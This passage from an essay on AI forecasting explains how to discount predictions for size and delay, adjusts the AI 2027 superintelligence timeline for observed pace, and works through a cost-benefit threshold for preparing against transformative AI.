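The urban rail projects in Flyvbjerg's research, where ridership averaged half the forecast, illustrate a discount on size. Cities built the lines and people rode them, so it would have been wrong to doubt that the trains would run, but about right to cut the predicted ridership by 50 percent. Similarly, if someone predicts that AI will add three percentage points a year to productivity growth and it adds 0.6, claim (b) is true, but the right discount on size was 80 percent.

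Herbert Simon's chess prediction came true about 30 years late. When his ten years ran out in 1967, a strict grader would have marked it false, but anyone who concluded that computers would never win at chess would have made a worse mistake than Simon's.

AI Forecast Ledger grades AI predictions in this strict way. One of its misses, the prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, may also be right but late, given how much code AI now writes at Google DeepMind. Albright's figure of fewer than half has the same limitation, because it counts innovations that arrived after 2000 as failures.

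People have measured the delay for some AI forecasts. Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders predict something in six months, it will take six to 18. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as in their AI 2027 scenario, and later raised that to about 75 percent. To adjust a predicted date, we divide the predicted wait by the pace. The scenario was published in April 2025 and reached superintelligence by the end of 2027, a wait of about 32 months. That wait becomes 49 months at 65 percent of the pace, or mid-2029, and 43 months at 75 percent, or late 2028. Both dates assume that the pace holds. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect it to fall as computing power and staff grow more slowly, before counting any help from AI with the research.

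Pushing every date back would be a mistake, though. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) found that forecast dates were too late about as often as they were too early. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

The date also depends on the exact claim. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers in one survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Full automation requires people to deploy the machines as well as build them, but part of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. Someone who quotes the earlier date for the later event makes a large error about when it will happen, even if they are right that both events will happen.

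Once a claim has a deadline, moving its expected date back lowers its probability. Suppose a quarter of the 2 percent prior for (c) falls before the end of 2030, which gives 0.5 percent. For a date this early, the lack of a clear productivity gain cancels out the capability results, so only the ratio of 3 for users and revenue is left. The final probability is 1.5 percent, compared with 14 percent without a deadline. A forecaster who has already lowered the probability shouldn't also move the date back for the same reason.

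### When a small probability still matters

A forecaster can think that (c) is probably false and still want to prepare for it. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of the event, multiplied by the harm that preparation would prevent, is greater than the cost. In other words, the probability has to exceed:

cost of preparing ÷ harm prevented if the event happens

Suppose a program costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of harm if AI proves transformative. It breaks even at a 2 percent probability, so a decision-maker only needs to know whether the probability is above that threshold. At our 14 percent for (c), the program prevents $7 billion of harm on average and is clearly worth it. At 0.3 percent, the bottom of our range, it prevents only $150 million on average, which is less than its cost.

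The calculation should count only the harm the program would prevent, which may be much less than the total harm. If the program would prevent only $5 billion of harm, the threshold rises to 20 percent and the program fails the test even at a probability of 14 percent. Sarma and colleagues similarly point out that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular action would change that chance.

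They also describe the harm that preparing too much can do. Money spent on unlikely scenarios can't be spent on present problems, and badly designed rules can favor large companies over new ones or discourage useful research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. And if a catastrophe is large enough, even a tiny probability of it can seem to justify almost any expense. How much to spend then depends on whether the probability is 0.1 or 0.001 percent, which we can't determine from any reference class for AI.

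For this reason Sarma and colleagues favor preparations that are useful whatever happens, such as government staff who can test AI systems and better ways of tracking what those systems can do. If the $1 billion program would bring $900 million in benefits even without a transformation, its net cost is $100 million and the threshold falls to 0.2 percent. Even someone at the bottom of our range for (c) should then support it.
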